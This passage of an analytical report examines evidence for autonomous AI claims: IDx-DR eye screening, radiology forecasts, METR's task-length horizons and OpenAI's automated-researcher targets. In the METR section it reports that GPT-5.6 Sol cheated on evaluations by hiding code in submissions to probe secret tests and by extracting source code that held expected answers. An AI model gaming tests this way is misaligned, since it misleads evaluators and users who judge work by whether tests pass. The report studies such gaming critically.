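The software is equally accurate in all three rows, but where the disease is rare, most of the patients it flags do not have it. About 40 more patients would get no result and need a retest or a referral.

A system that misses 26 people out of 200 may still find more cases than specialists do, because many patients never see a specialist. If half of the patients skip their examination, even a perfect ophthalmologist misses 100. The benefit therefore depends on whether the system reaches people who would otherwise go unexamined. It can, at least among the young. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100% in a randomized trial called ACCESS. Whether it saves sight is less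 certain, because most studies of AI eye screening measure accuracy rather than patient outcomes, as *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out.

The FDA accepted the risk of missed cases partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and patients should return for another test. If misses were independent from one year to the next, the software would miss only about 3 of the 26 a second time. The misses probably aren't fully independent, since the software's photographs cover less than half the area that the reading center examined, and it could miss damage outside its photographs every year.

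### Results in ordinary clinics

The least favorable results come from a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the system on 875 inpatients, and only 63.4% got a result. Staff couldn't take the photographs for 10.5%, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%. When the system gave a grade, it matched an ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2% of cases, was more severe in 41.0% and was milder in 4.8%.

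Much of the gap between Karlsburg's 63% and the American trial's 96% may come from the procedure. In Karlsburg, staff could not retake a rejected photograph or use eye drops to widen the pupils. The American trial allowed both, and only 64.7% of its participants had their photographs accepted on the first attempt. Practice also mattered, as the software rejected 46.9% of one medical student's images on the first day and none on the fourth.

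The disagreements over severity also look worse than they would under the American authorization, because the Karlsburg version sorted patients into four grades and specialists often disagree about the border between mild and moderate disease. For severe retinopathy, sensitivity was 94.4% among patients with usable images. Hunfeld and colleagues still concluded that a physician should continue to supervise the system, mainly because of its false alarms.

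Other studies found the same tendency to over-refer. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, which covered 758 patients, IDx-DR flagged 332 people, including 141 of the 142 who needed a referral. That comparison excluded 84 patients whose images IDx-DR couldn't use. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, a Danish study, also found many false positives and noted that there is no universally accepted threshold for judging such results.

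Measured accuracy also depends on how the correct diagnosis is determined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another. In the American trial, a separate scan of retinal thickness found swelling at the center of the retina in 19 patients. Expert readers had identified only 6 of them from photographs, while the software flagged 16.

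### Who answers for a missed case

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says that the developer, rather than the clinician, accepts liability for the diagnosis by contract, and calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. It makes commercial sense, because a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs would be unwise to take responsibility for a reading that no specialist has checked.

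Accepting liability also gives the developer a financial reason not to exaggerate, which a forecast on an investor call doesn't. But a company can accept liability because it expects few errors or because it expects few successful claims, so its acceptance isn't a measure of accuracy. A patient who loses sight years after an all-clear may struggle to prove that the disease was visible at the time. The clinic still has its own duties, such as ensuring that flagged patients get a referral.

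### Hinton's forecast for radiologists

In 2016, two years before the FDA's decision, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made a much broader forecast. He told a Toronto conference that "people should stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, according to Inside Story.

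The ten years have now passed, and the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than in 2016, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average salary rose 9% to $571,000 in 2025, and caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400 at its Rochester site (Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*).

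Hinton clarified in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI. That is a fair account of his forecast, which was about who would read images better. Gans, an economist who was in the room, also separates the forecast from Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. The forecast is hard to score because Hinton didn't specify which images, which radiologists or what error rate. He may well have been right on some narrow tasks, but there is no comparable evidence for the whole range of scans that a radiologist reads.

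The advice failed more clearly, because it assumed that better software would mean fewer radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists consult with other doctors, monitor patients and perform procedures. AI has also made scans cheaper and faster to produce, which increases demand for them. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician performs the final read, so a hospital that used software alone would lose that income however accurate the software was.

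Hospitals have adopted many AI tools under these conditions. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) counts 1,430 authorizations through the end of 2025, 1,094 of them in radiology. At the Mayo Clinic, AI software measures kidneys and flags possible clots and tumors, and the head of radiology calls it a second pair of eyes (The Decoder).

### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

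Europe has gone further by allowing software to report some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, the European Union's certification for medical devices, for ChestLink. This software issues a final report when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal, and leaves the rest to people.

Clearing a chest X-ray is harder than clearing a patient of retinopathy, because a "normal" result rules out many diseases at once. The developer can compensate with a very cautious cutoff, but then the software clears fewer X-rays and saves less work. To show by the rule of three that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared X-rays hides a serious disease, radiologists would have to reread 3,000 of them and find no misses. If the software clears one X-ray in five, a hospital needs 15,000 X-rays to collect that many.

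Recent FDA decisions on chest imaging concern products that still involve a doctor. In June 2026 the FDA gave First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up access to a promising device but does not permit its sale. Aidoc (2026), the developer, says that clinicians will keep final approval. In November the FDA cleared the two chest CT products in *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026) for sale as aids to physicians.

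The imaging company SimonMed (2026) is exploring fully autonomous chest X-ray reports. Its experimental model, trained on over 5 million X-rays from elsewhere, at first found 62.6% of lung nodules in the company's own patients. Further training on more than 150,000 of the company's X-rays raised this to 80.8%, though specificity fell. The initial shortfall is another example of the operating domain problem.

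### How far this standard of evidence transfers

The IDx-DR trial was manageable because it tested a single yes-or-no diagnosis of a fairly common disease. Its plan called for 149 patients with retinopathy. For a lung finding that appears in 1% of X-rays, a developer would need about 15,000 unselected patients to collect as many cases, and would have to repeat the analysis for every other finding it claimed the software could rule out. Deliberately recruiting patients with rare findings reduces the number of patients needed, but the developer must then show that they resemble the cases a hospital normally sees.

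The trial also tested a fixed version of the software. Under the 2018 authorization, the developer had to define in advance which changes would require it to return to the FDA. It returned with version 2.3 and evidence that this version could grade 95.18% of submissions, compared with 96.35% for version 2.0 (Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*). The developer ran a new study at eight clinics for a handheld camera that takes only one picture per eye (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*). Developers update cars and coding agents far too often to run a new trial each time.

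Coding tasks often have no single right answer either. Two programs can both solve a problem, and experts may disagree about which is safer to use. A coding agent can also do damage while reaching a correct result, whereas IDx-DR only gives an answer that people then act on. A developer could still set a pass mark in advance, as the IDx-DR trial did, by publishing the tasks, the graders and the highest acceptable failure rate before running the test, and could include every abandoned task in the results.

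## Predicting autonomy from the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasts about AI agents usually rest on a trend line rather than a pass mark fixed in advance. The best-known trend line comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR's headline figure is a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Developers and forecasters extend the line to estimate when agents will be able to do a week's or a month's work.

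### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a trading simulation run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

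To find those lengths, METR timed skilled professionals attempting the tasks. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, a kind of average that limits the influence of one very slow person. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

AI models then attempted each task about eight times, using software that let them run commands on a computer. A program scored the attempts, and METR counted each one as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the logarithm of the task's length, t. It can be written as

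p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. A straight line on such a chart means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

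### Four months, seven months or 89 days

METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and tested some of the models again. METR (2026) published these values in January.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
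| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had affected its measurements, so the table is only a rough guide to the current values. The horizons have kept growing since. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached at least 16. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its latest measurements, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

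The estimated doubling time depends on the year the trend line starts. The January update gives 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses roughly four months. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, use 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Lifland says his figure is longer because he gives more weight to the possibility of a partial return to the older, slower trend.

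The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although most of the models were the same. The new tasks lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite better, but acknowledges that it probably measures a slightly different trend.

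Equal steps on the chart may also require different amounts of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 can therefore take much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

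Nguyen and Fithian's finding doesn't refute the overall trend, because they also estimated each model's underlying ability directly, and after rescaling, those estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly. The finding is mainly a reason for caution about comparisons that begin inside the flat stretch, such as Anthropic's, which starts with Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, at a horizon of about four minutes.

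### Three readings for one model

The long tasks that matter most to a forecast have the fewest good measurements. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

How METR scores cheating can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same software. In some tasks the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR published three readings in June:

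| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

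The highest reading is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the choice of how to score cheating could move a forecast by a year and a half. Cheating also matters for oversight because a user who checked only whether the tests passed could accept it as finished work.

### Extending the line to a working week

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, forecasts that if the trend in task length continues, AI systems could become capable in 2026 of tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 of tasks that take weeks. It gives no probability for this forecast.

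Anyone can check the arithmetic. The wait for a longer horizon is the number of doublings required multiplied by the doubling time, d:

wait = d × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

A 40-hour week is 2.5 times as long as 16 hours, so going from 16 to 40 hours takes log₂(2.5), or 1.32, doublings. That would take 118 days at 89 days per doubling, or 5.3 months at four months per doubling. The table also includes METR's older doubling time of about seven months and a working month of 167 hours.

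| Doubling time | 16 to 40 hours | 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 3.9 months | 9.9 months |
| 4 months | 5.3 months | 13.5 months |
| 7 months | 9.3 months | 23.7 months |

Counting from May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon would reach a week (40 hours) in September or October 2026 at the two faster rates, and in February 2027 at the slowest. At four months per doubling, it would reach two weeks in February 2027, so Anthropic's statement follows from the trend it cites. But METR can't confirm that a model has reached 40 hours, because its tasks don't give reliable measurements beyond 16 hours.

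An error in the doubling time usually matters more than an error in the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and calculated that, at the older rate, AI would reach a one-month horizon in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay this by only 0.6 years, but a doubling time twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years. Their central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, or probably 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. They cautioned that most of the uncertainty came from factors this calculation left out, namely future changes to the trend and differences between their tasks and real work.

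*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends the 50% and 80% lines to 2,000 hours, or one working year. It omits models with readings above 16 hours and states that its dates are not forecasts of when agents will replace software products. It acknowledges that its error bands reflect the choice of models but not of tasks. The bands are therefore too narrow, given how much METR's change of tasks altered the trend.

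### From 50% to 99% reliability

Even if a forecast correctly dates the 40-hour horizon, people would still need to oversee agents at that point, because a model at its 50% horizon by definition fails half the time on tasks of that length. Anthropic nevertheless describes the trend as the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete". It also writes that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, but METR explicitly rejects that reading. The 16 hours refer to how long the tasks take humans, and agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster.

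How much shorter would the tasks have to be for a model to succeed 99% of the time? Claude Opus 4.5 provides an illustration. On METR's original suite its 50% horizon was 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Putting these two values into the formula for the curve gives

(27/289)^β = 1/4, so β ≈ 0.585

For a success rate of 99%, (t/289)^β must equal 1/99. Solving for t gives 0.11 minutes, or about seven seconds.

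Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying each minute. The chance of success then halves with each additional 50% horizon:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, a model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If h is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, it succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of length h × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about h/69. For a model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, that is about four minutes.

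Both figures are extrapolated far beyond the data. They illustrate the method but don't measure what Claude Opus 4.5 could do, let alone newer models. The two curves agree exactly at 50% but differ by a factor of nearly 40 at 99%, so a 50% horizon alone is a very poor guide to the horizon at high reliability.

Neither curve is clearly right. Ord found that his curve fitted METR's earlier results about as well as METR's own did, better for some models and worse for others. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's curve predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, over three times the measured 27. This may be because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord acknowledges. If a model fails quickly on some kinds of task but does well on others, its reliability would fall faster than his curve predicts at first, and more slowly as tasks get longer. METR's curve matches the measured 50% and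 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 only because they determine its β.

Measuring the 99% horizon directly would be difficult. By the rule of three, a model would have to complete 300 similar tasks without a failure to show a success rate of at least 99%, but METR's whole suite has only 228, of all lengths. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short and that any broken ones could distort the results. If the scoring program rejected correct answers on 2% of tasks, even a perfect model would score only 98%.

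To forecast when human involvement will end, forecasters therefore have to choose the required horizon and reliability themselves. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the required 80% horizon is one year of human work, and Lifland's is 125 years. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's moves the date in AI Futures Project's model from October 2028 to December 2029, while changing the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moves it by four months. Going from one year to 125 years requires about seven doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, these would take over two and a half years rather than 14 months, so the model must also assume that growth speeds up.

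### Can retrying make up the difference?

An agent can check its work and try again, so a 50% chance of success on one attempt may understate what it can do. If attempts were independent and someone could recognize a correct result, seven attempts would give a 99.2% chance of at least one success.

METR's data show that a model's repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In the July podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin points out that retrying helps only with the mixed group, so unlimited attempts would raise the success rate from about 50% to at most 67%. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the suite. When a model repeated a task, all its attempts had the same outcome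 in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

Retrying also requires a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. METR's tasks come with a scoring program, but a user who asks an agent to reorganize a company's records has none. Agents also do better when they check their work during an attempt, but the published horizons already include that benefit. In samples of failed attempts, Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1.

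Ord suggests that people may be better than AI systems at correcting their earlier errors. In METR's data, human success fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would have reduced it to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord notes that a mixture of stronger and weaker participants would produce the same pattern.

The uneven results could help a developer that can tell in advance which kinds of task the model always completes, because it could limit the operating domain to those. It would need to run each task many more times than METR, which now runs each one six times. A model that succeeds in all six runs could still fail up to 39% of the time on that task, at 95% confidence.

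### When failures are cheap

A 50% success rate can be good enough when a failed attempt wastes little time. In a small test on real problems in METR's own software, its maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge a model's solution. Suppose fixing a problem themselves would take 20 minutes. If they try the model first, they always spend 3.5 minutes on the review, and they spend the other 20 only when the model fails. Ignoring computing costs and mistakes the reviewer misses, they save time if the model succeeds more than 3.5/20, or 17.5%, of the time.

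This is a good argument for letting an agent work unwatched on an isolated copy of the software, but not for skipping the review afterward, because the savings depend on somebody rejecting the failures. The argument is much weaker for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money or deleting the only copy of a database. METR's horizon provides little information about such actions, because very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake.

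High-reliability horizons are also growing. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, and METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates. If so, the 99% horizon will reach any length that the 50% horizon reaches, but later. On Ord's curve, the lag would be 6.1 doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling. On METR's curve, with the slope calculated for Claude Opus 4.5, it would be 11.3 doublings, or nearly four years.

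That assumes that the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays the same. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Claude Opus 4.5 the 80% horizon was almost eleven times shorter. This gives some reason to doubt that 80% horizons will grow as fast as 50% horizons, though one model with wide error margins doesn't establish a trend.

### From clean tasks to messy work

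METR's tasks have clear instructions, automatic scoring, no other agents and few limits on resources. The environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. To test whether these conditions affect performance, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features of messy real work. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on both, which suggests that messiness delays progress but doesn't stop it.

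Measured performance also depends on the scoring method. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. A program can pass its tests and still be badly documented or hard for others to maintain.

Familiarity with the work also affects the measured horizon. In the test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the contractors' times predicted the models' success much better. One job, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. Three models failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. If the same ratios applied to longer tasks, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to one to three hours of a maintainer's work. That is a big assumption, because the comparison covers only four small jobs.

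Outside software, the time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how difficult AI finds it. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one of video tasks and one of a broad range of paid work, in which this time predicted AI success only weakly. Wiblin adds that software engineering is only part of AI research, so AI's progress on the messier parts could lag years behind its progress on software. He considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting when AI will match human abilities in general.

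Anthropic's internal data offer some evidence that the gap is closing in its own work. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such session, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Anthropic counted a session as successful only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections, so about one in four sessions on these problems still fell short. Engineers could also correct Claude during the sessions. A Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded, and Anthropic warns that changes in the workload can shift the figures.

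## OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028

On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He gave no probability for either. The Information reported that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was firmer on the same livestream, saying OpenAI expected to meet both dates.

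On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that "according to our measurements" it had the intern, and that it was making "strong progress" toward the automated researcher. The March 2028 target had not moved in 11 months, so its slip rate was zero.

It is less clear whether the promise stayed the same. 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026) describes a plan that Altman and Pachocki published in June, in which AI systems might be doing a considerable part of the research alongside OpenAI's researchers by March 2028. In September the aim was an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision".

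*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the 2028 system as one that would choose its own research questions and need less human input or supervision. OpenAI's description implies that people will still supervise AI research if the company meets its target.

### What the two milestones specify

The table applies the five parts of a checkable claim to both milestones.

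| | Research intern | Automated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Further "progress on deep learning and alignment" (making AI systems act as people intend) |
| Operating domain | Not stated, though the evidence comes from OpenAI's own research | Not stated |
| People who remain | People who direct the work, set priorities and judge results | Supervisors, whose duties OpenAI doesn't describe |
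| Error rate and baseline | None | None |
| Date | September 2026 | March 2028 |

The intern claim is easy to satisfy because it doesn't include an error rate. A system that completes one multi-day task in ten "can carry out" such tasks. A few days of work is perhaps 24 hours, but the longest tasks for which OpenAI quotes success rates take four to eight hours, so outsiders can't check the most impressive part of the definition.

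OpenAI also chose what to measure, took the measurements and announced the result. The developer of IDx-DR had to set its pass mark before the first patient enrolled, whereas Altman's 2025 statement gave no test for whether a system counted as an intern. OpenAI's claim may well be true, but the company took little risk of having to report a failure.

### Agent-workdays, spending and experiments

Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use coding agents. By mid-August 2026, the research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent runtime for every eight hours of human work, added up across agents running in parallel. Eight hours spent on a failed experiment count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one.

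Spending has the same weakness. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), put the October figure at $2,400 for the median researcher and $23,000 for one at the 90th percentile. Researchers clearly want the agents, at least when their employer pays, but unreliable agents can also push spending up, because an agent that needs five attempts costs about five times as much as one that needs a single attempt.

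The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. This measure is closer to research output, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, which would allow more experiments even without better agents.

OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reports 101 respondents. The headcount answer is a rough guide to how far OpenAI is from parity, at which staff would give up all their human colleagues to keep the agents. But the answers are guesses about a hypothetical, and the remaining 60% of the team would still be there to direct the agents.

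None of these figures shows that supervision can end. As the example from METR's software showed, agents can save time even if most of their attempts fail, as long as someone catches the failures.

Usage figures don't measure how well people catch agents' mistakes. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over 10% had at least 16. A researcher who divides an eight-hour day equally among 16 agents has half an hour for each. That may or may not be enough, and the usage figures would be the same in both cases.

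### How often the agents succeed

Success rates on real tasks are more informative. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. In over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, somebody had intervened at least once. Whether the intervention was a small hint or a rescue, those successes are evidence about a person and an agent working together.

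The November report gives success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate varied widely by type of work. It was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 72% for technical questions, but only 35% for launching a training run and 25% for writing code to run finished models.

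That variation makes the trend harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. For example, if 20% of delegated tasks were monitoring and 80% were code for running models, agents would succeed in 36% of them at the October rates. If researchers then delegated equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would rise to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

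METR's curve turns the November figures into time horizons. Taking 2.83 and 5.66 hours as the middle of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale, the October rates give

2^β = (0.65/0.35) / (0.54/0.46), so β ≈ 0.66

h = 2.83 × (0.46/0.54)^(1/0.66) ≈ 2.2 hours

The same calculation for March gives a steeper curve.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
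| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon barely grew. These figures are rough because each curve is based on only two success rates and the 80% values are well below the range of the data. But they suggest that agents have become much better at sometimes completing long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, and reliability matters more for removing supervision.

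### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam drew a similar conclusion from the September chart in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He estimated that their 80% horizon was about 15 minutes from January to July, with July close to the average. METR had measured an 80% horizon of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and Naam extrapolated one of about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times his estimate for agents inside OpenAI.

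After the November report, Naam estimated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon was 16 minutes, allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. A similar chart from Google gave a horizon of about nine minutes. Extrapolations from benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

Some of this gap exists because METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the code and work more slowly than its maintainers. Naam allows for a tenfold difference and argues that this still doesn't explain the whole gap. He is probably right that benchmark horizons overstate how long an agent can work reliably inside an AI company. His evidence that progress is slow is weaker, because it concerns the 80% horizon, and success on longer tasks improved quickly over the same months.

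### An outside test of open-ended research

OpenAI's tasks were mostly parts of a project that a person had designed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could handle a whole project. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt and how to detect when the data given to a model built for tables has changed.

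Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. It could not look up the answer because the original papers weren't public. Their authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but not to help with the research.

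The agents' early hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small tests with handpicked or artificial data. When AI reviewers rejected their drafts, they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, although that agent spent its money in just over two days.

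Two rejections out of two are compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 78%, so the test can't show that agents never succeed at such work. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. But their expectations didn't simply determine the findings, because nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question before the experiment expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and this didn't happen.

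The results are consistent with OpenAI's claim to have an intern, which covers only well-defined tasks. They also show how much more a researcher has to do than an intern. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, so the experiment needs repeating with newer models.

### From "intern on time" to "researcher on time"

OpenAI's September announcement invites the inference that, having met its first date, it will meet the next. The inference depends on four premises:

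1. The intern arrived on time.
2. A developer that met its first target will probably meet its second.
3. A researcher needs more of the abilities that an intern already has.
4. Those abilities will grow fast enough by March 2028, and nothing will delay them.

OpenAI has reasonable evidence that it has built some form of the research intern, since its agents complete a substantial share of well-defined tasks. It has not published whether, or how often, they complete tasks that take a few days.

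Meeting one target is only weak evidence that a developer will meet the next. If reliable developers meet 80% of their targets and unreliable ones 40%, and OpenAI was equally likely to be either, its chance of meeting a target was 60% before it met the intern target and 67% afterward. Even that small increase assumes that the two targets are equally hard, but the first was 11 months away when Altman named it and the second was 29 months away. Tesla opened its Austin service on time after five months' notice but missed its much broader forecast for half the US population.

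The third premise is the weakest. Kirgis's agents could execute a plan but couldn't tell when the plan was bad, and getting better at execution may not fix that. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote up to August. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

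This may be changing. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, the same group described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. These accounts are recollections rather than measurements, but they concern coming up with ideas, the ability that the 2028 system would need most.

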